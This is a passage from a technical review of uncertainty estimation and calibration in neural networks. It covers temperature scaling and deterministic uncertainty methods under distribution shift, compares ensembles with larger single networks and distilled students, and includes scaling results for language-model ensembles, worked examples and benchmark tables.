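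Other researchers have changed the distribution or the training. *Uncertainty Estimation by Flexible Evidential Deep Learning* (Yoon and Kim, 2025) uses a flexible Dirichlet distribution, a weighted mixture of Dirichlet distributions that can have several peaks. This mixture can express the belief that an image is either clearly a cat or clearly a dog, which an ordinary Dirichlet distribution represents poorly. *Generalized Regularized Evidential Deep Learning Models* (2025) and *Generalized Evidential Deep Learning* (2026) broaden the training framework, the second from a Bayesian perspective.

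Replacing the Dirichlet with a more flexible distribution would not by itself answer the objection, because Shen and colleagues' theorem does not require a Dirichlet output. With the same kind of loss, a more flexible output would only match the same fixed target more closely. Answering the objection would require showing that a new version's epistemic uncertainty on familiar inputs shrinks as the training set grows, as it does for an ensemble of networks trained on different subsets of the data.

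## What happens when the data shift

Most of the tests so far used data that either resembled the training data or came from classes absent from it. In practice, models often receive data that falls between these two cases. When a hospital replaces its scanner or fog settles over a road, the images change but the classes stay the same. Researchers call this distribution shift. Every input still belongs to a known class, so a test can measure whether the model's probabilities remain calibrated and whether its uncertainty is still higher on the inputs it gets wrong.

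### How temperature scaling lost ground

By 2019 temperature scaling was the standard correction, but researchers had mostly tested it on clean data. In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Fertig and colleagues (2019) compared it with ensembles of ten networks, Monte Carlo dropout and several other methods on data they made steadily worse. They used handwritten digits, CIFAR-10, ImageNet, newsgroup messages and 37 million records of online advertisements. On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet they applied 16 kinds of corruption, such as Gaussian blur, at five intensities. In the advertising records they replaced a growing share of the categorical entries with random values. They fitted each temperature on clean validation data and did not apply temperature scaling to the ensembles.

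On clean and slightly corrupted images, the methods had similarly low ECE. As the corruption grew, every method became less accurate and worse calibrated, but the temperature-scaled network deteriorated much more than the ensemble. It was still better calibrated than an unscaled network on the images, but on the advertising records, scaling made the Brier score worse. The ensemble had the best Brier score on those records at most levels of shift, although dropout did better once more than 60% of the entries were random.

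Variational inference beat the ensemble by a wide margin on rotated and shifted digits, but the researchers struggled to make it work on ImageNet and on text, and they caution that the ranking of methods on digits did not carry over to the other datasets. They also found that an ensemble of five gave most of the benefit of an ensemble of fifty. Two methods that confined the randomness to the last layer did worse than a plain network on shifted images, and a Gaussian process as the last layer did no better than those two. These designs are older than SNGP, but the results suggest that changing the output layer alone may not be enough to handle shift.

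#### Why a fixed temperature fails

Temperature scaling fits T once on held-out data, but the temperature needed for calibration depends on the current data. The earlier two-class network gives every input a confidence of 0.9 but is right only 70% of the time. A temperature of 2.59 lowers its confidence to 0.7, which matches its accuracy. Now suppose that blur reduces the accuracy to 60% but leaves the logits unchanged. The scaled network's confidence stays at 0.7, so its ECE rises from zero to 0.10, and calibrating it would require a temperature of 5.42. Scaling still helps here, because the unscaled network would have an ECE of 0.30.

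Real corruptions change the logits too, but confidence usually falls by less than accuracy does. An ensemble can also become less confident because its members disagree. Three members that all give class A a probability of 0.9 on a clear image might give 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4 on a blurred one, which lowers their average to 0.7 without any refitting. An experiment by Ovadia and colleagues fits this explanation. They trained networks on ten newsgroup topics and tested them on messages about ten others. Only the ensemble had consistently higher entropy on the new topics, and temperature scaling hardly raised the entropy.

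Later work has measured how much the best temperature changes when the data shift. *Robust Calibration with Multi-domain Temperature Scaling* (2022) fits a separate temperature to each of 76 versions of the ImageNet validation set, one clean and 75 corrupted, and compares these with the temperatures its method predicts. Such a method needs labeled examples of shifts like those that will occur in use, which few users have. *When does distribution shift break graph neural networks calibration?* (2026) studies networks that classify the nodes of a graph, such as the members of a social network. It derives a formula for the best temperature after a shift, and the predictions had a correlation of 0.99 with the temperatures that worked best. Giving every node its own temperature did not protect against the shift, because the function that sets those temperatures is fitted beforehand and makes the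 same mistake as a single temperature.

*Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested pretrained models for geospatial data under increasing amounts of cloud. At the third level of cloud, one model had an ECE of 0.400 before temperature scaling and 0.403 after it, so the scaling no longer helped. Replacing the output layer with a Gaussian process roughly halved the overconfidence under heavy cloud, with similar accuracy, but it also tripled the ECE on clean data, from about 0.036 to 0.108. This suggests that the change lowered the model's confidence on all images, rather than only on cloudy ones.

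#### Models that start out underconfident

The discussion above assumes a network that is overconfident, or at best calibrated, on clean data. The newer vision models that Hekler and colleagues tested are underconfident on clean images, and for them a shift can improve calibration. The tests used 95 corrupted versions of ImageNet and two sets of real photographs, including ImageNet-V2, a new sample collected in the same way as the original. Moving from ImageNet to ImageNet-V2 lowered the ECE of ConvNeXt, BEiT and EVA by 0.022 to 0.037 and raised that of three older designs by 0.016 to 0.051.

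Temperature scaling can therefore make these models' calibration worse. Suppose a two-class network has a confidence of 0.7 and an accuracy of 80%. The best temperature is 0.61, which raises the confidence to 0.8. If a shift then lowers the accuracy to 70%, the unscaled network is perfectly calibrated and the scaled one has an ECE of 0.10. Hekler and colleagues found that scaling raised EVA's ECE by 0.018 at the fourth level of corruption and by 0.034 at the fifth. Isotonic regression and splines, which had beaten temperature scaling on clean ImageNet, lost most of their advantage as the corruption increased and sometimes did worse.

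The calibration of new designs can still worsen when the data shift. When the researchers fine-tuned the same designs on photographs of skin lesions and corrupted the test images, ECE rose with the error rate for all of them, including ConvNeXt and BEiT. They attribute the robustness on ImageNet to pretraining on huge numbers of similar images. A simpler explanation is that the models were somewhat underconfident on ImageNet before the shifts, which happened to offset that underconfidence.

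### Ranking mistakes on corrupted images

Most deterministic uncertainty methods (DUMs) appeared after the 2019 comparison. Postels and colleagues ran a similar test on several of them. Because DUQ and DDU produce a score rather than a probability, their ECE can't be computed, so the researchers measured how well each score separates a model's right answers from its wrong ones. They call this calibration, but it is a weaker property because it depends only on the order of the scores. Since a single temperature barely changes how inputs rank, the plain softmax network in these experiments roughly indicates how a temperature-scaled one would do.

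They report AUROC and a new measure, the relative area under the lift curve (rAULC). To compute it, one sorts the N predictions from least to most uncertain and finds the accuracy Fᵢ among the i least uncertain, for every i from 1 to N. If F is the accuracy over all N predictions, the area under the lift curve is:

AULC = (1/N) Σᵢ (Fᵢ / F) − 1

The rAULC is this number divided by the AULC of a perfect ordering, in which every right answer comes before every wrong one. A perfect ordering scores 1, random ordering would give 0, and a negative score means the model tends to be more certain when it is wrong.

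Suppose a model makes four predictions that, ordered from least to most uncertain, are right, wrong, right and wrong. The running accuracies are 1, 0.5, 0.67 and 0.5, with a mean of 0.67. Dividing this mean by the overall accuracy of 0.5 and subtracting 1 gives an AULC of 0.33. The perfect ordering has an AULC of 0.58, so the model's rAULC is 0.57. The model's ordering has an AUROC of 0.75.

#### The experiments

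The image classifiers were ResNet-50 networks trained on CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100. The test sets, CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-100-C, contain images altered by 15 types of corruption, each at five severity levels. For each corruption, Postels and colleagues pooled the clean images with those from all five levels, computed the measure, then averaged it over the corruptions and five training runs.

They also tested segmentation on two datasets, Cityscapes-C and CARLA-C. Cityscapes-C contains street scenes with the same 15 corruptions. For CARLA-C, they used a driving simulator to render scenes in which conditions change gradually. The training scenes were all set at midday, and the test scenes ran from midday until the sun was five degrees below the horizon, at four levels of rain.

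The table gives the rAULC. MIR is the density method that trains the network to reconstruct its input.

| Method | CIFAR-10-C | CIFAR-100-C | Cityscapes-C | CARLA-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One network, softmax entropy | 0.708 | 0.596 | 0.737 | 0.818 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.829 | 0.726 | 0.785 | 0.730 |
| Ensemble | 0.833 | 0.713 | 0.751 | 0.812 |
| SNGP | 0.766 | 0.623 | 0.759 | 0.813 |
| DDU, density | 0.441 | 0.339 | 0.542 | −0.038 |
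| MIR, density | 0.697 | 0.514 | 0.564 | 0.619 |

On the CIFAR images, SNGP did better than softmax entropy but closed only about half of the gap to the ensemble on CIFAR-10-C and a quarter on CIFAR-100-C. On Cityscapes-C, SNGP and the ensemble performed about equally, with SNGP slightly better on rAULC and slightly worse on AUROC (0.833 against 0.835). The density scores did worse than the entropy of an ordinary network on all four datasets. DUQ also did worse than softmax entropy on CIFAR-10-C, scoring 0.614, and its training failed on CIFAR-100 because the class centers became too noisy.

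Monte Carlo dropout did surprisingly well on three of the four datasets. On familiar images it had done little better than a single temperature-scaled network, so its extra passes seem to help mainly under shift. But they are slow. With ten passes, dropout took 5.17 milliseconds per CIFAR image, compared with 0.36 for an ordinary network, 0.44 for SNGP and 0.49 for DDU.

#### How far the conclusions hold

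Postels and colleagues conclude that SNGP is the only DUM that consistently beats softmax entropy under shift, but their own results on CARLA-C show a tie. SNGP had an rAULC of 0.813 against 0.818 for softmax entropy, and an AUROC of 0.853 against 0.854, differences too small to matter. The claim that the ensemble was best on CARLA-C holds for AUROC (0.863) but not for rAULC, on which the plain network came first. CARLA-C is also the most realistic of the four tests, so the strong result there for softmax entropy, which needs the least compute, slightly weakens the case for DUMs.

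The objection to comparing AUROC between models with different errors also applies to both measures. Dividing by the perfect ordering was meant to remove a bias toward accurate models, but it can introduce a bias against them. In the earlier example, where a model corrected ten errors but its AUROC fell, its rAULC would also fall, from about 0.47 to zero.

This limitation of the measure matters most when the models being compared differ in accuracy. The CIFAR-10 ensemble classified 91.0% of the clean images correctly and the ordinary network 88.2%, so the measure may understate the ensemble's lead. The limitation probably does not explain DDU's low score, because DDU was about as accurate as the ordinary network (88.4%).

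A better defense of DDU is that Postels and colleagues tested its feature density without its softmax entropy. DDU had also done well in Mukhoti and colleagues' own segmentation test.

The version of DDU that Postels and colleagues tested may also have been a poor one. It got an AUROC of 0.663 at distinguishing CIFAR-10 images from house numbers, while Mukhoti and colleagues reported 0.979. The networks Postels and colleagues used were also weaker in general, with 61% accuracy on CIFAR-100 compared with 81% in Mukhoti and colleagues' work. The figure of 0.441 for DDU is therefore probably too pessimistic, but it is hard to tell by how much, since nobody seems to have repeated the test with stronger networks.

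A density score can detect OOD data very well and still rank mistakes poorly, and this is not specific to DDU. DCU, another density method, first trains the network to tell individual images apart and then to classify them. It had the highest clean accuracy of all the methods on CIFAR-10 (94.5%) and detected house numbers better than the ensemble did (0.992 against 0.937). But in the same set of experiments, its rAULC on CIFAR-10-C was only 0.706, about the same as softmax entropy and far below the ensemble's 0.833.

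Postels and colleagues offer two explanations. One is that features carry information unrelated to whether the answer is right, and density responds to it. The other is that a density fitted to one network ignores how the features would vary with different weights, which an ensemble captures. The first seems to account for more of the result, since SNGP's feature extractor also has fixed weights but SNGP did much better, probably because its uncertainty comes from its predictions.

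Another experiment used digits rotated by up to 180 degrees to test whether stronger constraints on the features help. Stronger regularization was clearly associated with a better ranking of mistakes only for MIR. For DUQ, it was associated with a worse ranking, with a correlation of −0.83. These results add to the earlier doubts about preserving distances between raw images.

### Why the ratings disagree

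Gillis and Trappenberg gave a more favorable assessment of these methods in their July 2026 survey. They rated DUQ, DDU and DUE "high" for OOD detection, the same as deep ensembles, and SNGP "medium to high". For calibration, they rated all four "medium to high" and ensembles "high".

The OOD ratings are compatible with what Postels and colleagues found, because detecting unfamiliar inputs and detecting mistakes are different tasks. Suppose a test set has 100 clear images, of which a model classifies 95 correctly, and 100 foggy ones, of which it classifies 60 correctly. A score that detects fog perfectly, and nothing else, has an AUROC of 1 for separating foggy images from clear ones. Its AUROC for separating wrong answers from right ones is only 0.75, because it is the same for every foggy image, whether or not the model classified it correctly. If the model instead classifies 90 of the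 foggy images correctly, that second AUROC falls to 0.59.

Pooling clean and corrupted images favored the density scores. Most mistakes fall on the heavily corrupted images, so a score can identify some of them just by detecting corruption. Feature density ought to be good at that, but it still did worse than softmax entropy.

The "medium to high" rating for calibration is harder to defend. Gillis and Trappenberg define their scale partly by the shifted data of Ovadia and colleagues, and "medium" means clearly better than the confidence of an ordinary softmax network. DUQ and DDU did worse than the entropy of an ordinary network on every shifted dataset where they had results. The survey's main source for this rating is the paper that introduced DDU, whose good ECE came from the temperature-scaled softmax output on clean images. The survey cites Postels and colleagues only as a caution that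 these estimates are sensitive to architecture and training. Gillis and Trappenberg do warn that the ratings combine studies with different networks, datasets and shifts, and are only indicative. The rating is reasonable for clean data, but someone who expects shift should not rely on it.

The developers of *probly*, the software library for uncertainty estimation, reached a similar position from their own benchmark in November 2026. They expected the rankings of methods to conflict between tasks, because selective prediction depends on total uncertainty on familiar data, while OOD detection depends on the epistemic part. Deep ensembles were among the best methods across tasks, and the developers recommend DDU as a sound alternative when efficiency matters. Neither task tests how well a model ranks its mistakes on gradually worsening images, so the recommendation does not show how DDU would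 do there.

### Real shifts instead of artificial ones

Blur and digital noise are convenient for testing because a program can add them in any amount, but results on them do not always hold for natural shifts. *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues) is the broadest study of natural shifts discussed here. The researchers trained 420 models on eight tasks. In one, the models learned to assess breast density from one type of mammography scanner and were tested on images from others. In another, they learned to classify tissue slides from three hospitals and were tested on slides from two more, which used different stains. Other tasks moved from American retinal photographs to Indian and French ones, from wildlife cameras in some places to those in others, and from photographs of objects to sketches and clip art.

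For each task, the study combined five training methods with ten ways of correcting the output afterward, and measured ECE and the Brier score on both clean and shifted data.

#### Simple and specialized corrections

Several recent corrections are said to be robust to shift. One of them, energy-based scaling, gives each input its own temperature based on the overall size of its logits. It also needs images unrelated to the task, for which the researchers used photographs of textures such as fabric and bark. In previous comparisons, only energy-based scaling had used such extra images, so Roschewitz and colleagues gave them to the ordinary methods too. They added an amount equal to about 10% of the held-out data and labeled each image with an equal probability for every class.

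With the extra images, plain temperature scaling did at least as well as energy-based scaling. Having the images made a statistically significant difference, but the type of correction did not once all the methods had them. This held even for mammograms and tissue slides, which look nothing like photographs of fabric.

In temperature scaling, adding the texture images can only raise T, because their target is an equal probability for every class and the loss on such a target keeps falling as T grows. In the two-class example with 100 held-out inputs, adding ten texture images with the same logits would raise T from 2.59 to 2.88 and lower the confidence from 0.70 to 0.68. If a shift then reduced the accuracy to 60%, the ECE would be 0.08 instead of 0.10, but on clean data it would be 0.02 instead of zero.

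The study found that, on many of its tasks, corrections that used the extra images were clearly better on shifted data but sometimes substantially worse on clean data. A single temperature helps by lowering the model's confidence on every input, and the model learns nothing about the shift itself. This may still be worthwhile for a user who is sure that the data will change.

Density-aware calibration adjusts the temperature for each input according to how far its features are from those of the training examples. This resembles what DUMs such as SNGP do, but the method works on a network that is already trained. It helped a great deal on the mammograms, made calibration worse on the tissue slides with two of the corrections, and did little on several other tasks. These mixed results suggest that distance from the training data is not a reliable guide to how much confidence a model should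 lose.

Changing the training loss gave a more consistent gain in models without any later correction. Combining label smoothing with a penalty on low-entropy predictions worked best. It had the lowest ECE under shift on seven of the eight tasks, and half the ECE of ordinary training on two of those seven. After temperature scaling or another correction, the choice of loss made almost no consistent difference.

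#### Starting from a foundation model

Roschewitz and colleagues also fine-tuned foundation models, large networks that other groups had pretrained on huge, varied image collections. These were substantially better calibrated under shift than networks trained from scratch, whichever correction the researchers applied. Size did not explain this, since calibration tended to get worse as networks trained from scratch grew, and a vision transformer that started from pretrained weights was better calibrated than one of the same size trained from scratch.

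This favors single models, because a fine-tuned pretrained network needs no more compute at prediction time than any other network of its size. The fine-tuned models still needed a correction, since temperature scaling with the texture images improved their calibration under shift. That variant also gave the best average of clean and shifted calibration on six of the eight tasks.

#### Ensembles, and when to scale them

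The researchers formed each ensemble by drawing three models at random from those they had trained for a task. The members could therefore differ in design, which probably makes them disagree more than the members of an ordinary deep ensemble. Even with three members, the ensembles were better calibrated under shift than their individual members, whichever correction the researchers used. The improvement was larger on the Brier score, which also reflects the ensemble's higher accuracy.

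Temperature-scaling each ensemble member before averaging always gave a lower ECE on the shifted data than scaling the average did. On clean data, scaling the average gave the lower ECE for five of the eight tasks, as in Rahaman and Thiery's experiment on CIFAR-100.

Both results occur because averaging calibrated members makes the ensemble underconfident, which worsens calibration on clean data but helps once accuracy starts to fall. ConvNeXt and EVA were also underconfident on ImageNet, though for a different reason. But a user cannot know in advance how much underconfidence a shift will offset, and after a mild shift the ensemble might still be underconfident.

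The texture images, which had helped single models, often made ensembles worse. On the retinal photographs, mammograms and tissue slides, they raised the calibration error even under shift. An ensemble of scaled members already assigns relatively low confidence to its predictions, and higher temperatures can make it underconfident.

The best results came from ensembles of fine-tuned foundation models, with each member scaled on ordinary held-out data before averaging. Ensembles of networks trained from scratch were so much worse calibrated that pretraining seems to matter more than averaging. A good pretrained model is therefore a sensible starting point when there is only enough compute for one forward pass. Averaging three of them still improved calibration under shift, but tripled the computation needed for prediction. The improvement remained with both temperature scaling and its specialized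 successors.

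## A larger or distilled network in place of an ensemble

In most of the tests so far, the ensemble was compared with a network the size of one of its members, so it used several times as much computation. A user with enough computation for an ensemble could train one larger network instead. Whether that works as well depends on why ensembles help. If the disagreement between members provides something that no single network has, a larger network cannot replace the ensemble. But if averaging is only one way to get a better predictor, an equally good single network should work as well.

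### What disagreement measures

Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022) argue for the second answer in *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?* They collected 137 CIFAR-10 models of 32 designs and 78 ImageNet models that other researchers had trained. They also built ensembles of four or five separately trained copies of one network, using ten designs on CIFAR-10 and three on ImageNet.

Instead of entropy, their main analysis uses a simpler measure of how spread out a prediction is:

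U(p) = 1 − Σₖ pₖ²

Like entropy, it splits into the members' average uncertainty and a term for their disagreement, which is the variance of the members' probabilities summed over the classes:

U(p̄) = (1/M) Σₘ U(pₘ) + V

V = Σₖ [ (1/M) Σₘ pₘₖ² − p̄ₖ² ]

Here pₘₖ is the probability that member m assigns to class k. For the three members that assign probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4 to class A, the ensemble's uncertainty is 0.420, the members' average uncertainty is 0.327, and the variance is 0.093.

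The variance is also exactly the amount by which averaging improves the Brier score. If the score sums the squared differences over the classes instead of averaging them, a prediction p for an input with true class y scores:

B(p) = Σₖ pₖ² − 2p_y + 1

The members' mean probability for the true class is the ensemble's probability for it, so the last two terms are the same for the average member and for the ensemble. Only the first term differs, which gives:

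(1/M) Σₘ B(pₘ) − B(p̄) = V

This equation has its sign reversed in the paper's main text but is correct in the appendix. In the example, if A is correct, the members' mean Brier score is 0.273 and the ensemble's is 0.180. If B is correct, the scores are 1.073 and 0.980, so the difference is 0.093 in both cases.

Disagreement therefore makes an ensemble better than its average member. Abe and colleagues question the further claim that disagreement signals shifted data in a way that a single network cannot. If that claim were true, members should disagree more on a shifted image than on a familiar one even when their average uncertainty is the same for both.

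They tested this on new photographs collected in the same way as the original datasets, on artificially corrupted images, and on CINIC-10, which has the same ten classes as CIFAR-10 but takes its images from ImageNet. Members disagreed more on the shifted images, but the difference almost disappeared when the researchers compared images with the same average member uncertainty. It was about 1% for five WideResNets on CINIC-10 and for five AlexNets on the new ImageNet photographs. The extra disagreement arose because the shifted datasets contained more images on which each member was uncertain.

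There were exceptions under heavy corruption, but they did not follow a consistent pattern across designs. For example, the members of one DenseNet ensemble disagreed considerably more than expected on images with the strongest Gaussian noise. As the original hypothesis predicts, a Gaussian process trained on 25 points from a one-dimensional function had much higher variance outside the training range, even at the same level of noise.

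These results are a good reason to be cautious about treating an ensemble's disagreement as a pure measure of epistemic uncertainty. They do not show that one member's uncertainty is an equally good warning sign, because calculating the average member uncertainty requires running every member. They also don't show whether disagreement helps with images from unknown classes, such as house numbers shown to a CIFAR-10 network, because all the shifted images belonged to classes the networks knew.

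### One wide network against four small ones

Abe and colleagues compared an ensemble of four ResNet-18 networks with one wider network, a WideResNet-18-4. Both had a Brier score of 0.084 on CIFAR-10 and 0.210 on CIFAR-10.1, a newer test set. The ensemble's accuracy was 94.26% on CIFAR-10 and 86.10% on CIFAR-10.1, nearly identical to the wider network's 94.28% and 86.26%.

Two models can have the same average score and still do well on different images, so the ensemble and the wider network were compared image by image. Their improvements over a single ResNet-18 had a correlation of 0.81 on CIFAR-10 and 0.76 on CIFAR-10.1. Averaging and widening therefore helped mostly with the same images.

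Some correlation is inevitable because neither method can improve much on an image that the single ResNet-18 already classifies almost perfectly. But Abe and colleagues also compared pairs of ensembles and pairs of single networks with similar performance, and a statistical test could not distinguish those results from the results for an ensemble paired with a single network. Comparing an ensemble of VGG-11 networks with the same wide network gave a similar result, with Brier scores of about 0.093 on CIFAR-10 and 0.48 on CINIC-10.

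A single network's accuracy on familiar data usually predicts its accuracy on a given shifted dataset very closely. A model is effectively robust if it does better on the shifted data than this relationship predicts. In tests on the larger collection of models, ensembles were not effectively robust. On ImageNet, their errors on the original and the new photographs fell on almost the same line as those of single models, as did their NLL and Brier scores. Ensembles that mixed different designs did no better.

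This is compatible with Ovadia and colleagues' finding that ensembles cope better with shift than single networks do. They compared ensembles with single networks of the same design as the members, and an ensemble predicts better than its members even without shift. The evidence on calibration is weaker. ECE on familiar data was a poor predictor of ECE on shifted data, so there was no reliable trend to compare ensembles with, and on CIFAR-10.1 the ensembles had somewhat better ECE than expected.

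Abe and colleagues gave more weight to natural shifts than to synthetic corruptions, and the natural shifts were fairly moderate. Under the strongest corruptions, single networks departed from the line too, although their results still overlapped heavily with those of the ensembles. The comparison also matched the wide network and the ensemble by performance rather than by computation, so it does not show that the wide network needs less computation. Abe and colleagues acknowledge that a single network that matches an ensemble can be difficult to train, whereas adding members reliably improves almost any network.

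### The errors that language models share

A language model can be seen as a classifier whose classes are the possible next tokens, or pieces of text, so the same questions apply to it. Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, measured how ensembles of such models change as the members grow. They divide the members' average NLL, L̄, into three parts:

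L̄ = E + [L_ens − E] + [L̄ − L_ens]

E is the irreducible loss, which comes from the unpredictability of text. L_ens is the ensemble's NLL, so the second part is the error that remains after averaging, including errors shared by all members. The third part is the improvement from averaging, called the spread.

They mostly average the members' logits instead of their probabilities. If two members give one of two tokens probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5, averaging the logits gives 0.75, while averaging the probabilities gives 0.7. With averaged logits, the spread is 0.112 nats whichever token comes next, so a user can calculate it without knowing the answer, as with the variance and the Brier score.

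The data came from 72 comparisons among public models and 35 settings of small models that the researchers trained themselves to predict one character at a time. The test text was from August 2026, to reduce the chance that the models had already seen it. In every family, both the spread and the remaining error fell roughly as a power of the number of parameters N:

spread ∝ N^(−γ), remaining error ∝ N^(−α)

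| Model family | γ (spread) | α (remaining error) | Projected share of reducible loss captured at a trillion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 0.200 | 0.285 | 19% |
| DataDecide, C4 data | 0.162 | 0.240 | 17% |
| DataDecide, Dolma data | 0.152 | 0.256 | 19% |
| Qwen 2.5 with Qwen 3 | 0.118 | 0.276 | 33% |
| Delphi | 0.200 | 0.326 | 20% |
| Character models | 0.082 | 0.170 | 13% |

With these exponents, making Pythia models ten times larger cuts their disagreement by 37% and the error that averaging can't remove by 48%. An ensemble therefore removes a growing share of the reducible loss as the models get larger. But it is still projected to leave at least two thirds of that loss at a trillion parameters, so low disagreement among language models is poor evidence that they are right.

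The result depends on the irreducible loss, which nobody can measure directly. The researchers estimate it at 0.317 nats per byte of text, with a range of 0.260 to 0.334. The trend would reverse if the true value were below a threshold that varies from 0.144 to 0.204 across the public model families. These thresholds are all below the estimated range, so the direction of the trend seems fairly safe, but its size is uncertain. For Qwen, the projected share runs from 17% to 42%.

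Another experiment gives some support to the idea that disagreement contains information a single model lacks. The researchers estimated how wrong the smaller models were at each point in a text by treating a stronger model's predictions as the truth. For the largest models tested in the four public families, spread explained 27% to 54% of the variation in this error, while the entropy of one model explained 10% to 27%. But for the small character models, entropy was the better predictor at every size. The experiment did not include the entropy of one larger model with as many parameters as the whole ensemble, which would have been a closer test of Abe and colleagues' argument.

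### The same number of parameters

An ensemble of S models with N parameters each needs about as much computation, for both training and prediction, as one model with S × N parameters trained on the same data. The ensemble has the lower loss if its spread is larger than the improvement from making a single model S times bigger. That improvement shrinks faster than the spread as models grow, so the two power laws imply that the ensemble has the lower loss beyond some size.

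The larger model usually still has a lower measured loss than the ensemble, but the gap narrows as the models grow. In one comparison, all the character models trained on the same 8.5 billion bytes. An ensemble of three models with 6.5 million parameters each had a loss of 0.918 nats per byte, against 0.859 for one model with 21.4 million. Three models with 50.7 million parameters each had a loss of 0.795, against 0.764 for one with 170 million. The gap fell from 0.058 to 0.031. In both cases, the single model had about a tenth more parameters than the three combined, which slightly exaggerates its lead.

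The predicted crossing points are very uncertain. For two Pythia models against one twice as large, the estimate ranges from 2.9 trillion to 1,600 trillion parameters per member, whereas the largest Pythia model has 12 billion. For the DataDecide models, Ravanbakhsh and colleagues instead matched total training computation, which allows the single model more data, and the estimate ranges from 20 billion to 750 billion parameters per member.

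Some ensembles already outperform a single larger model. Two DataDecide models with 371 million parameters each had a combined loss of 0.5594, compared with 0.5650 for a 759-million-parameter model trained on the same amount of data. The pair tied with a 598-million-parameter model that had more data and used nearly the same total training compute. However, all these models were taken from partway through training, so none was at its best. Ensembles also won more often on specialized material such as chess games, chemical formulas and formal proofs, where the spread could be several times higher than on ordinary text.

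Ravanbakhsh and colleagues see their findings as conflicting with those of Abe and colleagues. In practice, the two sets of findings are similar at the sizes tested, because a larger single model usually did better on ordinary text than an ensemble using the same computation. They differ more about what to expect at greater scale, where the evidence is extrapolated.

### When data are scarce

Larger models may stop being an adequate replacement when the training data run out. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, limited their language models to 200 million tokens of web text and let them go over it many times. With the usual training settings, a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million because it overfitted. Increasing the weight decay to as much as 30 times the normal value fixed this, and the loss then fell steadily with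 size. With N in billions of parameters, it followed:

loss = 3.43 + 0.05 / N^1.02

According to this formula, no model trained in this way can get below 3.43, however large it is. Ensembles of 300-million-parameter models approached a limit of 3.34 as members were added, and three members were enough to get below 3.43. Both limits are extrapolations, and the single-model limit is based on only four model sizes. But the single-model limit varied by no more than 0.02 across three sets of runs, much less than the 0.09 gap between the two limits.

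Kim and colleagues also found that the settings that produce the best single model don't produce the best ensemble. With weaker weight decay and more passes through the data, each member overfitted more, but the ensemble's limit improved to 3.27. Fredsgaard and Schmidt had earlier found that weaker weight decay also worked better for ensembles of much smaller networks.

The extra capacity may not have closed the gap because data often contain several features that are each enough to classify most examples. Kim and colleagues cite a theory that a single network tends to learn only one such feature, while separately trained ensemble members learn different ones. A bigger network has room for all of them, but ordinary training puts little pressure on it to learn more features than classification requires.

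### Ensembles that share part of their training

Developers can save computation by training one model part of the way and then splitting it into several copies, each of which sees the rest of the data in a different order. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues split their character models at different points and compared the resulting spread with that of fully separate models. If f is the fraction of training that the copies share, the fraction of the spread they lose is approximately:

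lost fraction = 0.857 × f^0.445

If two models share the first half of their training and then split, the pair needs a quarter less training computation but loses about 63% of the spread. Sharing only the first tenth saves 5% and loses about 31%. Sharing the first nine-tenths loses about 82%.

Ensemble members trained with LoRA, which freezes a finished or partly trained model and trains only small added matrices, did even worse. Their spread was two to four times lower than that of full copies split from the same model. These results help explain why methods that build many variations around one trained network, such as the Laplace approximation, gained so little over a single temperature-scaled network in Ashukha and colleagues' tests.

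Rewarding disagreement during training did not solve the problem. A split copy rewarded for differing from its partner reached 2.3 to 2.7 times the usual spread, but the members' individual predictions got worse, which canceled 93% to 106% of the added benefit. Disagreement is useful when it comes from members that are good in different ways, but training can also create it by making one member worse.

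### Training one network to copy an ensemble

Distillation transfers what an ensemble has learned to a single network, called the student. The developer first trains the ensemble and records its averaged predictions on the training inputs. The student then learns to match these predictions, usually along with the true labels:

loss = (1 − β) · NLL + β · KL(p̄ ‖ p_student)

The second term is lowest when the student reproduces the ensemble's probabilities, and β sets the balance between the two terms. At prediction time, the user needs only the student.

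Unlike temperature scaling, distillation can reduce refinement error. If the ensemble gives different probabilities to two kinds of input that an ordinary network treats alike, the student is trained on those probabilities and can match them only by learning to distinguish the two kinds.

Kim and colleagues distilled an ensemble of eight 300-million-parameter models into a single 300-million-parameter student, which kept 83% of the ensemble's improvement over the best single model. The student's loss was below 3.43, the limit for ordinary models of any size. Because the student was no larger than one ensemble member, lack of capacity had not held the single models back. A student trained to copy just one 300-million-parameter model also improved on its teacher.

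In their study of structured prediction, Reich and colleagues distilled ensembles of nine models for finding names in text and ensembles of seven for translation. The table compares individual models with the ensembles and with students distilled from the ensembles. BLEU measures how much a translation overlaps with a human one, and higher is better.

| Task and measure | One model | Ensemble | Student |
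|---|---|---|---|
| English names, F1 | 91.1 | 91.7 | 91.5 |
| English names, balanced ECE | 0.055 | 0.030 | 0.033 |
| German names, F1 | 81.7 | 83.5 | 82.9 |
| German names, balanced ECE | 0.085 | 0.043 | 0.057 |
| English to German, BLEU | 27.1 | 28.7 | 28.3 |
| English to German, ECE | 0.037 | 0.010 | 0.011 |
| German to English, BLEU | 30.6 | 32.7 | 31.8 |
| German to English, ECE | 0.049 | 0.015 | 0.015 |

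The students kept about 60% to 80% of the ensembles' gains in F1 and BLEU, and 68% to 100% of the fall in ECE. The students' loss included label smoothing, but the single translation models in the table were trained without it. Single models with label smoothing had BLEU scores of 27.5 and 31.0, so label smoothing accounts for only a small part of the students' advantage.

For calibration alone, temperature scaling is simpler than distillation and may work better. On the German names, a single scaled model had a balanced ECE of 0.041, lower than the unscaled student's 0.057. The two methods also work together. When Reich and colleagues temperature-scaled the ensemble and trained a new student on it, the student had a balanced ECE of 0.036 and an F1 of 84.3, which was higher than the ensemble's F1. That score comes from one student, though, and the F1 scores of the nine individual models had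 a standard deviation of about 0.8, so the student may have beaten the ensemble by chance.

Storing the teachers' predictions can take an impractical amount of space. The translation models assign probabilities to 32,000 word pieces at every step, and saving all of them for the training set would have taken about 17 terabytes. Saving only the 64 highest probabilities at each step reduced this to 64 gigabytes, and saving more did not consistently improve the students. The number of teachers does not affect the storage needed, because the developer saves only their average prediction.

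### Keeping the disagreement

A student network trained by ordinary distillation learns only the average of the ensemble members' predictions. As *Scaling Ensemble Distribution Distillation to Many Classes with Proxy Targets* (2021) points out, the student keeps the ensemble's total uncertainty but loses the information about how much the members' predictions differ.

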